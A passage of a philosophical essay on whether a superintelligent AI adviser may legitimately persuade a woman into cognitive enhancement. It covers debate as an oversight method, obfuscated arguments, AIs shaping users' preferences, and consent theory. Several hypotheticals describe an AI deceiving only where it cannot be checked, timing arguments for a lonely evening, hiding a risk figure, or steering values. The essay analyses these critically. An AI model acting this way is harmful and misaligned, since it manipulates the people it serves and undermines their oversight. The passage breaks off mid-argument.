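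Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The AI has nothing to gain from the procedure, but the clinic does, and the AI may rely on the clinic's research.

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps making predictions that later come true, people can recognize her expertise without acquiring it. Mara could likewise check whether the AI has been right about which jobs, apartments and holidays she would like.

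This is good evidence about jobs and holidays, but weaker evidence about a procedure that would alter the person who later decides whether the AI was right. An AI with a hidden aim could also give Mara excellent advice on everything she can check and mislead her only where she can't. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether laypeople can settle such disagreements well, even by assessing the experts instead of the issue.

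### Refusing to be moved

Some people deal with arguments they can't assess by ignoring them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this habit in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and finding him obviously right. He then read Velikovsky's critics, found them obviously right too, and kept changing his mind as each side replied to the other. He concluded that if false arguments in some field seem as convincing to him as true ones, he should disregard how convincing they are and keep the view he started with.

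The calculation for the indifferent advocate supports him, since Mara should stay at 0.30. But if she ignored her own adviser completely, she would be treating it as certainly indifferent to the truth, and she has evidence that it isn't. It would be more reasonable for her to decide before the conversation how far the AI's recommendation alone should move her, so that she responds to her trust in it and not to its eloquence. If she had settled on 0.81 and then found herself certain, she should suspect the extra confidence unless she could point to something in the argument that she had checked.

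McKenna doubts that persuasion by AI makes people less rational. Someone who changes her mind because an AI gave her good arguments is responding to new evidence. She may have to judge some of the AI's claims by how far she trusts it, but people also lie and make mistakes. Few people can think through most questions without help, and talking to an ill-informed friend may be worse than talking to an AI. McKenna is more worried that a few companies could dominate the "marketplace of arguments" by producing arguments in huge numbers.

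This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Mara should distrust the AI merely because it is an AI. But two equally trustworthy speakers can leave her with different amounts of evidence. Suppose she is also 90 percent sure that a friend argues only for what is true, and assumes that otherwise he argues regardless of the truth. In either case he is only as persuasive as the human advocate. If he convinces her, her estimate should rise to 0.93, compared with 0.81 for the AI. Her own judgment adds a second check, because she would probably have rejected his argument if it was wrong. However, she would also reject it in 40 percent of the cases in which he was right.

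McKenna also suspects that AI may never be much more persuasive than people, because people are naturally wary of anyone who might not have their interests at heart. AI models have since outperformed elite debaters in experiments, which weakens that reassurance but doesn't show that an AI could reach 98 percent.

Resisting persuasion can also do harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists "stubbornness against persuasion" among the ways advanced AI could damage people's reasoning. If people know that AI can argue well for anything, they may become skeptical of all arguments, including good ones. Society might then fail to act on what AI research uncovers, which might include truths as disruptive as evolution once was. MacAskill and Moorhouse also report an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence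 in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months. Participants who resisted every clever argument would have kept their false beliefs.

Alexander accepts a version of this point. He is glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously, because only they can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong. But while society can leave that work to a few people, Mara can't leave it to others when the argument is about how she should live her own life.

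If she ignores the AI and refuses, by her own estimate there is an 81 percent chance that refusing is a mistake. Refusing could still be reasonable, because at those odds she should accept only if a mistaken enhancement would be less than about four times as bad for her as a mistaken refusal. If she thought it would be nine times as bad, she should wait until her estimate reached 90 percent, which would require her to be about 95 percent sure of the AI.

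MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall. They suggest that a system could earn trust on questions whose answers people can later check, such as forecasts and mathematical problems, and that this trust might extend to more controversial subjects. Mara would still have to decide how far to extend it, because an excellent record in mathematics shows that the AI reasons well but not that it knows what she would mind losing.

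### Setting one AI against another

Perhaps Mara could check the argument with help from a second AI that tries to refute it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems try to win a debate by taking turns making short statements for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

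A debate can also make a long argument short enough to judge. If one AI makes an argument with a hundred steps, the other can challenge only the step it thinks is false. The first AI defends that step with smaller steps, and the second challenges one of those, until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that a judge with limited computing time could in theory settle a much larger class of problems by watching two perfect debaters than by judging answers directly. They also tested a simple image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59 to 89 percent when two AI debaters, each trying to win, chose the pixels.

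Khan and colleagues tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for different answers to questions about a story that only the models could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill may be less dangerous when both sides have it.

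Those debaters were far less capable than current models. The judges were at a disadvantage because they hadn't read the story, so a debater could often help them by quoting the right sentence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate experiments often use judges who lack decisive evidence. Mara, however, might be unable to assess the evidence even if she had all of it.

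Later experiments with people have found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19, which many already had strong views on. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, to about 70 percent. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which is closer to Mara's situation, lowered their accuracy by 1.3 percent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, which still left them wrong about two times in five. They also seemed to improve on related topics, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but this could easily have been chance. Judges who felt very confident afterwards were more often right, and those who had been less confident beforehand gained more. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive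 Biases* (2026) examines a likely source of judges' errors by testing whether deliberate rhetoric gives one side an advantage even when the right answer is known.

These accuracy figures can go into the same formula. Suppose Mara watches a debate and sides with the AI that favors the enhancement. Assume also that she is equally likely to err whichever side is right. If she judges as accurately as the people in Khan's experiment, her estimate should rise from 0.30 to 0.76. If she is right 70 percent of the time, as with the COVID-19 claims, it should rise to 0.50. To reach 0.9, she would need to judge about 95 percent of such debates correctly. Unlike her trust in the adviser, this evidence doesn't depend on either AI being honest.

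Mara would also need some assurance that the opposing AI was really trying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI debaters are less persuasive when they argue against what they believe. If both systems believe that the enhancement suits her, the one assigned to oppose it may argue less well. She could then infer the systems' beliefs from its weak case, which is useful if she trusts those beliefs but doesn't help her check them.

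### Errors that nobody can find

Debate works badly if the dishonest side can hide a mistake from its opponent as well as from the judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion, in which a few steps are wrong but every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not which steps are wrong, and the debater who built the argument may not know which ones either. This looks to the judge just like a sound argument whose opponent has run out of objections.

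Suppose the AI predicts Mara's enhanced life in a hundred steps, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being right. The chance that all hundred are right is only about 37 percent. If the opposing AI challenges any one step, Mara will almost certainly find that it is right, and she may wrongly conclude that the whole prediction is too.

The honest debater could object that an argument this long is unreliable even if nobody can find the error, but a judge who always accepted that objection would also reject sound arguments of the same length, and with them many true conclusions. Researchers have proposed stricter rules for debates, but the problem remains open. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that a 2025 attempt to show how debate could help produce honest systems still had to make assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

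Mara could limit the problem by accepting only short arguments in which she can check every step. She would then miss any truth about her own future that takes a long argument to establish, perhaps including the reason she would, on reflection, want the enhancement.

### When there is no answer to look up

In the experiments that measured accuracy, the researchers knew the right answers, but nobody knows whether Mara should mind becoming a different sort of person. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used subjective questions, so it could not measure the judges' accuracy. Without that measure, Mara can't tell how well she is judging debates about her own life, and developers can't easily train debaters to help her judge them better.

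Debate could still settle some of what she needs to know. The two systems might agree on how many people regret the procedure, or find that their disagreement depends on a single study. But they could agree on every fact and still leave her to decide how much weight to give a year of feeling like somebody else.

On Railton's account, there is a fact about what suits Mara, and it depends on what a fully informed version of her would want for her. But neither Mara nor the researchers can consult that version to find out which debater was right.

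Arguing about a person's values can also change those values, whereas a debate over whether a story mentions a red car doesn't alter the story. If the AI persuades Mara to stop caring whether the enhanced person would be her, it removes one of the costs of the enhancement, and the procedure may then suit her better than before. The Bayesian calculations assumed that nothing said to her could change whether the enhancement suited her. If persuasion can help make it suit her, her later satisfaction is weaker evidence that she was wrong to refuse.

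### Enhancement as a way of checking

The procedure would improve Mara's memory and reasoning, which aren't good enough for her to check the AI's case. The AI could truthfully tell her that she could judge the enhancement better if she had it.

Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) give this thought some support in *Autonomy and Enhancement*. They note that philosophers disagree about what autonomy is, but argue that most of the main accounts connect it with the ability to reason. Someone who draws better inferences, understands her situation more accurately and examines claims more critically is generally more able to govern her own life. Cognitive enhancement should therefore usually increase autonomy, partly by helping people recognize bad arguments and resist manipulation.

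Their evidence comes largely from studies of conformity. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because others in the room had done so. Later studies found that more intelligent people were less likely to conform. Schaefer and colleagues knew of no similar studies on deception, and they expect enhanced people to remain open to some manipulation. They quote a suggestion that intelligent people reject "all but the most cogent messages". That tendency would protect Mara better from a clumsy persuader than from a superintelligence.

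The enhancement would make her much cleverer than other people, but probably still far less clever than her AI adviser. Suppose it cut the AI's success rate with false arguments from 98 to 90 percent, and left its success rate with true ones at 99 percent. If the AI were indifferent to the truth, its success would raise her confidence in its conclusion only from 0.30 to 0.32. She would need a much larger improvement before she could learn much from her agreement, and the same reasoning would then support a further enhancement, and another after that.

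Mara would have to accept the enhancement before she could use it to check the case for accepting it, and her enhanced self would decide whether to reverse it. Her better reasoning may make her a more reliable judge of the surgical risks and the AI's statistics, but it is less clear whether this would help her judge if her earlier self was right to want to stay as she was.

Schaefer and colleagues say that the usual remedy for weaker reasoning is to help a person decide more autonomously, most commonly through education. The AI could therefore start with something much smaller than brain surgery, such as teaching Mara enough statistics to read the clinic's data, giving her a tool that keeps track of a long argument, or offering her a mild drug that improves concentration for an afternoon. She could then return to the argument as more or less the same person.

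People who have already had the enhancement could check some of the argument for Mara. But if nearly all of them would recommend the procedure whether or not it suited her, their agreement would add little evidence, for the reason Goldman gives about the guru's followers. She might learn more from anyone who had the procedure and reversed it within the year. They have lived both with and without the enhancement, though they may no longer be able to follow the reasoning that made sense to them while they were enhanced.

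## Whether matching an idealized preference makes the persuasion legitimate

Even if Mara can't check the AI's case, the AI might defend arguing with her by pointing to where the argument leads. A defender could reason as follows:

1. If Mara were better informed and more reflective, she would want the enhancement.
2. The AI's arguments give her part of that information and reflection.
3. The closer a choice is to her idealized preference, the more fully it is her own.

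Therefore the AI respects Mara when it argues her into the enhancement.

This would explain why a friend who points out an overlooked fact seems to help someone decide, rather than deciding for her. It would also make the AI's methods matter much less, since a carefully chosen reason or a well-timed conversation could count as respectful as long as it led Mara to the right choice.

### Where her reflection would end

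Premise 1 is true only if Mara's reflection can lead to just one conclusion, and it may lead to several. Suppose she begins by thinking about her mother's memory loss and comes to believe that her own memories make her who she is. When she later asks whether the enhanced person would be her, she concludes that the procedure would protect the most important part of her.

Now suppose she begins by asking what makes her herself, and decides that it is her slow, roundabout way of thinking, which the enhancement would replace. When she later considers memory loss, she sees it as a risk worth taking to keep thinking that way. She has considered the same facts in both cases and thinks she has reasoned well in each, but she wants the enhancement only in the first.

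More information wouldn't help, because she isn't missing any. If what suits her depends on what she would want after reflecting, nothing outside her reflection can show which order was right. By contrast, if she were predicting an eclipse, she could eventually find out which line of reasoning had gone wrong by watching the sky.

It is also unclear which experiences count as reflection. Perhaps a well-informed Mara should have spent a simulated month with the enhanced memory. If nearly everyone who tries it wants to keep it, premise 1 may be true only if that month is included. The month might teach her something she couldn't learn in any other way, or it might just get her hooked. Mara could decide for herself how to reflect, but she may be as torn about that as she is about the enhancement.

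This matters more when the AI making the prediction also does the arguing. It can predict that Mara will accept and then choose the order that leads her to accept. It could have predicted a refusal just as accurately if it had planned to use the other order. So the accuracy of its prediction, which we have assumed from the beginning, doesn't show that the enhancement suits her better than her present life.

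The best reply is that most orders may lead to the same conclusion. The AI could simulate Mara's reflection in a thousand orders. If she ended up wanting the enhancement in 970 of them, the order would hardly matter. If she wanted it in 560, whoever chose the order would largely decide the result. Even then, the simulations could rule out some options. If she never came to want a version of the procedure that weakened her attachment to her friends, that version would almost certainly be a mistake for her.

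A defender can rightly add that Mara's present values also depend on accidents of order, such as which friends she met first. But nobody arranged those meetings to get her to accept an operation. The AI could make its influence more like such accidents by choosing the order at random or letting Mara choose it. It should also tell her how often she refused in the simulations.

### The right conclusion for another reason

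The AI might argue Mara into the predicted conclusion without the reflection that would have led her there. Suppose it predicts that she would eventually want the enhancement because she loves languages and would come to see how many she could learn. Explaining this properly would take months, but the argument about memory loss would persuade her in an evening, so the AI uses that instead. She then makes the choice she would have made on reflection, but out of fear of losing her memory rather than love of languages.

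Her reason affects what she does next. If, four months after the procedure, a company released a drug that prevented memory loss, Mara might have the enhancement reversed, although on reflection she would have kept it for the languages. She might also have chosen a version that protected old memories well but did little to help her form new ones.

Giving her part of the information also doesn't always bring her closer to the choice she would make with all of it. Suppose that ten facts together favor the enhancement. The first four might favor refusing, and the first six might favor a riskier procedure that the last four rule out. If the AI stops after six, she knows more than half the facts but would make a worse choice than her original refusal.

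Nobody holds friends to such a strict standard, though. A man might quit smoking because a friend points out how much it costs, even if with more thought he would care most about his lungs. The friend has not wronged him. A good reason is often enough, even if it isn't the person's best one, and he can discover the others later.

This reply is fair when a choice is easy to revise, but Mara has only a year. The AI could largely meet the objection by starting with the reasons it expects to matter most to her on reflection, even if another reason would persuade her faster. But it can't do this if she can't yet understand those reasons. In that case its other arguments don't supply part of her reflection, however persuasive they are, and premise 2 is false.

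### Manipulating someone for her own good

Manipulating someone for her own good poses a problem for Premise 3. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to support her autonomy, since she ends up doing what she had decided. But it would have been better to help her honestly, which suggests that the manipulation was pro tanto wrong even if it was justified overall. If all that mattered was whether her choice matched what she wanted on reflection, there would be nothing to regret about his method.

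Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it reduces autonomy could deny that Irving did anything wrong. Or she could say that he reduced Tonya's autonomy briefly but increased it overall, which would explain both the regret and the justification. But some people think it is wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, since romantic love often involves a good deal of it. If Buss is right, the AI could manipulate Mara without reducing her autonomy, but it might wrong her in some other way.

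On Renzo's view, someone who manipulates a person to help her achieve her own goal has adopted her happiness as his goal, but he still imposes it on her. He doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue her goals. Noggle, by contrast, thinks manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, so there may be little to object to if the AI leads Mara to the choice that suits her and she makes no mistake on the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Noggle's account explains why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

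Mara's case is harder to defend than Tonya's. Tonya had made a decision, and Irving held her to it. Mara has decided to refuse the enhancement, and only a hypothetical Mara has decided to accept it. Irving's counterpart would therefore be a friend who tricked her into sticking to her refusal while the AI was trying to change her mind. The AI is more like the teacher in the Encyclopedia's example, who manipulates a student into taking a class that later improves her career options and her ability to reflect critically on herself. But that student, unlike Mara, need not have already decided to refuse.

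The AI's defender can reply that Irving and the teacher used tricks, whereas the open argument leaves the answer to Mara and so doesn't impose anything on her in Renzo's sense. This is a good defense, but it depends on how the AI argues. It would be just as good if the AI were honestly mistaken about what Mara would want, and being right about that wouldn't make the lonely evening any more respectful.

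Premise 3 therefore conflates two ways a choice can be someone's own. It can fit what she would want, and she can make it herself. A friend who knows Mara well might buy her the coat she would have bought herself, but Mara still didn't choose it.

### When persuasion changes the scores

The AI might also change Mara's preferences while appealing to them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function scores each outcome, and developers usually train an AI system on a single, fixed one. The paper instead lets the scores depend on the person's "cognitive state", which the AI can influence and which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences.

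In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist. He scores the first one the AI shows him at minus 100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one at plus 100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them should therefore convert him if it will have more than two chances to show him something.

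Suppose Mara scores possible lives from 0 to 10. Before the AI persuades her, she gives her unenhanced life 8 and an enhanced life 2. Afterwards she gives them 3 and 9. The right choice depends on which scores the AI uses.

| Scores the AI uses | Leave her as she is | Persuade and enhance her | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she gives before persuasion | 8 | 2 | Leave her |
| Those she gives after persuasion | 3 | 9 | Enhance her |
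| Those she gives while living each life | 8 | 9 | Enhance her |
| The average of before and after | 5.5 | 5.5 | Neither |

The scores Mara gives after persuasion clearly favor the enhancement, but she will give them only if the AI persuades her, so the AI would be using the result of its persuasion to justify it. Using the scores she gives while living each life may seem fairer, but it would lead the AI to seek whichever version of her was easiest to please. If the AI could talk her into giving her unenhanced life a 10, then under this rule it should do that instead, because she would give her enhanced life only a 9.

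Always using her earlier scores would cause a different problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. If the chatbot keeps trying to satisfy his initial preferences, it may encourage those ways of thinking and make it harder for him to outgrow them.

The AI could instead make a change only if Mara would score it above no change both before and after persuasion. It would then leave her unenhanced, because she would score the procedure above no change at only one of those times. But it could still offer smaller compromises that she would welcome whether or not it persuaded her. For example, if she would score life with a wearable memory aid at 9 before persuasion and 5 afterwards, she would prefer the aid to no change both times.

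This protection has a serious drawback. Railton's dehydrated traveler, Lonnie, might score milk at 8 and clear fluids at 2, then reverse his preference once somebody explained what was wrong with him. His scores could be exactly the same as Mara's, but his later ones should obviously count. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's example can make the AI's influence seem desirable. The numbers alone may therefore not be enough to determine which scores should count.

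A rule that required agreement would also become stricter as the AI became more persuasive. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by every set of scores the person could come to have. A superintelligence might be able to make Mara hate the memory aid, or make her hate her present life instead. If every possible Mara had a veto, the AI could do almost nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when preferences change, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, sometimes allowing only inaction.

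One way to distinguish Mara from Lonnie is to ask why the scores changed. Lonnie wanted to feel better all along and only learned what would help. Suppose the AI first gives Mara all the relevant facts without arguing for anything, and she rescores her unenhanced life at 7 and the enhanced life at 5. She would still refuse. If the AI's arguments then move her scores to 3 and 9, they have probably done so largely by changing how much she cares about staying the same person. If the facts alone had moved her scores to 4 and 8, her case would look much more like Lonnie's.

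Facts and values aren't always easy to separate, since the choice and order of facts can affect what she cares about. But recording her scores at each stage would at least show how much of the change came after she had the facts. If most of it did, the AI could no longer say it had simply informed her.

### Tarsney's test

Christian Tarsney offers a standard that depends on what a person would think if she were better informed, but avoids most of the difficulties of imagining an ideal version of her. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, says that someone is in "semi-ideal conditions" for making a choice if she:

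- has been presented with all the available information relevant to it; and
- has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity, for example on the public internet. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person understands everything she reads, reasons well or has unlimited time. He defines an AI's statement as manipulative if it tends to move someone's behavior further from what she would endorse under these conditions. As in Railton's account, the standard is what her better-informed self would think appropriate for her in her actual situation.

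Tarsney keeps the conditions modest because nobody can know what a perfectly informed and rational person would choose. A rule based on that person's choices would encourage AI developers to act on their own views about what is good for people. An AI might then exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise, or hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects because it thought people would overreact. Researchers can, however, give people information and time and see what they choose.

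Mara has already read the clinic's information and thought about it for weeks. If she would still refuse after seeing everything publicly available and taking another six months, then on Tarsney's definition the AI would be manipulating her by getting her to accept, even though a Mara with unlimited powers of thought would want the enhancement. If six months of reading would lead her to accept, the AI could argue for the enhancement without manipulating her.

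Researchers could test this by randomly dividing 200 people who have refused enhancement into two equal groups. One group gets the information and six months to think, while the other talks to the AI. Suppose 30 people in the first group accept and 85 in the second. If the groups are similar, and people usually endorse what they choose, then about 30 of those who talked to the AI would have accepted under semi-ideal conditions. At least 55 of the 85 who accepted would have refused under those conditions. If 80 people in the first group had accepted, the AI's results would look far less suspicious.

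Tarsney thinks such experiments would take too much work to run on every AI system. He suggests training "defensive systems" that add missing context to other systems' statements. One of these might tell Mara that one in five people feel like somebody else for a while. He also discusses a proposal by Evans and colleagues that people ask an AI whether a day of research on a topic would significantly change their minds. Mara could ask this, but Tarsney points out that a very capable AI might subtly discourage such questions or answer them misleadingly without saying anything clearly false.

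Tarsney deliberately defines manipulation by its outcomes. His definition doesn't require hidden influence or an intention to manipulate, so it applies even if an AI has no mental states. But if Mara would accept enhancement under semi-ideal conditions, waiting for a lonely evening to persuade her wouldn't count as manipulation. Tarsney thinks it matters more whether an AI leads people to choices they would endorse on informed reflection than whether it bypasses their deliberation. Someone who agrees with Renzo about imposed goals will think this leaves out part of what is wrong.

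Order matters here too, because somebody has to arrange six months of reading. But researchers could try several orders and see whether people's choices differed, without simulating anyone's mind.

### Approval afterwards and in advance

People often defend interference by saying the other person will be grateful later. The AI may be confident that Mara will be grateful, because nearly all the enhanced people it knows about are glad they went ahead.

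But the persuasion may have produced that gratitude, just as the procedure might. If the AI convinces Mara that staying the same person doesn't matter much, she will judge its conduct with that belief and probably approve. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns during training that soothing her health worries will satisfy her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up genuinely satisfied with an unhealthy diet that would have horrified her at the start.

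Almost any successful change of values could win approval in this way, so Mara's approval, like her agreement, may be weak evidence that the change was good for her. If she later regrets the enhancement, that is much stronger evidence that something went wrong, because both the persuasion and the procedure made her more likely to approve of it. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she gave it after learning exactly how the AI had chosen its arguments and their timing.

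Mara could instead approve the AI's methods before she knows which conclusion they will lead to. When she first gets an AI adviser, she might tell it to point out serious mistakes, give her both sides, and never raise a major decision when she is lonely or tired. She would be agreeing to a way of being persuaded, so her approval wouldn't depend on wanting an enhancement. The later persuasion couldn't have produced that approval either.

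Mara might approve too much, because she can't imagine everything a superintelligence could do within those rules. She might also approve too little and rule out a conversation she would have found valuable. An AI could even persuade her to accept generous rules, and the same problem would then arise in that earlier conversation. The safest time to ask her is before the AI plans to change her mind about anything in particular, and she should be able to tighten the rules at any time.

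A person can approve of a method of persuasion without wanting its result now, and the result can still be bad for her. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He hasn't pursued it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life. He might approve of the encouragement in advance and regret it afterwards.

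Mara can also judge a change in her values while it is happening. Some changes seem legitimate because the person takes part in them. She notices her view shifting, can find out why, discusses it with people who disagree, and can turn back. Other changes give her no chance to correct them. To let Mara take part, the AI could argue in small steps and leave her alone for a few weeks after each one. She would go on only if she still thought the last step was sound.

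Mara could approve every step in a series and still reach an outcome she would once have hated, because a slightly different Mara approves each step. She could guard against this by writing a letter, before the first conversation, about what she most wants to keep and why. If she later decides that the letter was wrong, she should at least be able to explain why.

The table compares these tests for Mara.

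| Test | When her later yes passes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized preference | She would want the enhancement after ideal reflection | Different kinds of reflection may give different answers |
| Semi-ideal conditions (Tarsney) | She would endorse accepting, given public information and time | It allows manipulative methods that lead to the right choice |
| Approval afterwards | She is glad that the AI persuaded her | The persuasion or the procedure may have made her glad |
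| Approval in advance | The AI used only methods she had already accepted | She may not foresee what those methods can do |
| Change she can correct | She could notice, question and reverse the shift at each stage | Many small steps can add up to a change she would have rejected |

The tests fail in different ways, so an AI that passed several of them would have a much better defense than one that passed only one. Persuading Mara on a lonely evening could easily pass the first three tests, but it would fail the fourth if she had ruled out such timing. Arguing with her openly could pass all five, but only if the AI gave her enough time.

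### Protecting her deliberation from outside pressure

Suppose most of Mara's colleagues accept the enhancement, and within three years she can hardly keep up with them. A well-informed Mara might then want the enhancement mainly to keep her job. The AI's prediction would be correct, and accepting might be in her interest, but she might also prefer that nobody in her profession needed the procedure. If this is why the AI expects her to change her mind, it should tell her so rather than present her need to compete as something she would discover about herself by reflecting.

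Advanced AI could also relieve some of this pressure. It might handle the parts of Mara's job in which enhanced colleagues outperform her, manage her money, and persuade the clinic to keep its offer open. She could then think for several years without losing much by waiting. Competition would continue, but it would have less influence on what she came to value. If she then chose the enhancement, it would be less likely that she did so only because she had run out of alternatives.

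Such protection could go too far. Competition sometimes helps by exposing bad ideas, and a person who doesn't have to face the consequences of her beliefs may hold on to a foolish one for years. Her colleagues might also reasonably complain if she had an AI to protect her position and they didn't.

Persuasion is especially hard to keep out because Mara needs other people to help her think, and a friend who shows her a flaw in her reasoning may also be trying to win her over. If the AI blocked everyone who wanted to change her mind, she would lose much of what she needs for reflection, and the AI would have more influence over her. It would do better to let her hear from other people and limit its own efforts to persuade her. For example, it could spend the first year answering her questions and finding her the best critics of the enhancement, without arguing for either side.

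## Whether a yes won by superhuman argument counts as consent

Suppose Mara changes her mind after several conversations with the AI and signs the clinic's form. She is competent, and nobody threatened her. The surgeon needs to know whether her signature permits him to operate. Showing that the AI treated her badly would not settle this, because a persuader can wrong someone without invalidating her consent.

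### When influence becomes control

In their 1986 book, Faden, Beauchamp and King rank influences by how much they control a person. They hold that coercion always controls her and persuasion never does. Manipulation falls in between, and it defeats consent only if she would find it hard to resist. A person can therefore consent under some influence, as long as nobody else substantially controls her decision. A receptionist who flatters Mara a little while she fills in the form may be manipulating her, but the form still counts.

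Superhuman argument fits this scale badly. It looks like persuasion, which is supposed never to control Mara, yet she might find it harder to resist than most manipulation. But her ability to resist can't be all that matters. If someone truthfully tells her that the building is on fire and she can smell the smoke, she can't help concluding that she should leave. A firefighter who carries her down a ladder with her agreement still has her consent. The AI's argument is worrying because it might be just as irresistible if it were wrong.

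The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation, such as a guilt trip, from "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mental states at once. Philosophers usually think global manipulation takes away the victim's free will, but few have asked whether ordinary manipulation does something similar on a small scale. An AI that talked to Mara every day for years could fall between the two, since it might gradually change much of what she thinks and wants.

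### Her state of mind or the other party's conduct

Much of the recent theory of consent comes from a dispute about lying to get sex. Tom Dougherty argued in 2013 that people waive only the rights they intend to waive. Someone who agrees to have her ears pierced permits one person to do one thing and implicitly rules out a dirty needle. On his view, if what happens has any feature she would have refused to accept, she did not consent to it.

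In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) agree with Dougherty that lying about a "deal breaker" invalidates consent, even if the fact seems trivial to everyone else. But they reject his explanation, partly because of a case he raises himself. Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, which would have made Courtney refuse. Dougherty has to say that Courtney's consent is invalid, although Candace is blameless. Bromwich and Millum think it is valid, because Candace didn't know about the skis' history either and so could not have controlled Courtney's decision by hiding it.

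They distinguish what a person must understand from what the other party must disclose. Someone who knows a fact that would decide another person's answer, and has reason to think it would, can control the decision. She does control it if she lies about the fact or omits it when her silence implies something false. For example, a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one deceives his patient by implying that the list is complete.

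This helps with the case where the AI hides from Mara that one in five people feel like somebody else after the enhancement. The AI knows she fears this, and she believes its account is complete. If she would have refused had she known, hiding the figure makes her consent invalid, even though the feeling nearly always fades. If she would have accepted anyway, the AI has still wronged her, but the surgeon may go ahead.

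Dougherty's view has more trouble here. Mara might refuse if she learned only about the feeling, and accept if she also learned how quickly it fades. An anonymous referee of Bromwich and Millum's paper pointed out that the view doesn't explain which unknown facts should count in such cases.

Bromwich and Millum also object that Dougherty's view treats some cases of regret as violations of consent. Suppose Mara found her first months after enhancement flat and would have refused had she known they would be. Dougherty's view implies that the surgeon operated without her consent. On Bromwich and Millum's view, whether consent is valid depends on what happened up to the moment she agreed, so later regret or gratitude can't change it.

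Maximilian Kiener's *Voluntary Consent* (2023) also looks at how the two parties deal with each other. Kiener asks whether the influence can be justified to the person who consents. The AI could easily justify to Mara its choice to start with the facts that mattered most to her, but its choice to wait until she was lonely would be much harder to justify.

Other philosophers treat deception more leniently. Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, holds that deception undermines consent only when it conceals a strong deal breaker. A deal breaker is weak, in his sense, if the person would not have cared about it had her life gone slightly differently. The AI might consider becoming somebody else a weak deal breaker for Mara, who perhaps picked up that fear from a novel last winter. Bromwich and Millum would reply that she has the fear, however she came by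 it, and that the AI controls her just as much by hiding what would trigger it. They accept that threats vary in strength, because some are easy to resist, but they don't think lies about deal breakers do. *Consent and Deception* sides with the lenient view, and adds that a serious deception may be wrong partly for reasons other than its effect on consent.

In most of these examples, the deceiver also receives the consent. In Mara's case, the AI persuades her and a surgeon operates. Bromwich and Millum allow that other people's actions can make consent involuntary, so the surgeon's honesty would not make Mara's consent voluntary if the AI had controlled her decision. His honesty might excuse him if he had no way of knowing about that control.

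But a surgeon who learns that a superintelligence argued Mara out of a firm refusal should probably look into how it did so. Bromwich and Millum describe a similar duty. A doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury must assess whether he can decide for himself before she accepts his agreement to a risky treatment, even if that means a psychiatric evaluation and a delay.

### The control argument

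Even if the AI told Mara everything and never pressed her, a skeptic could argue as follows:

1. Consent is invalid if another party controlled the answer.
2. A party that could have obtained either answer by choosing its words controls the answer.
3. A superintelligence could have obtained either answer from Mara.

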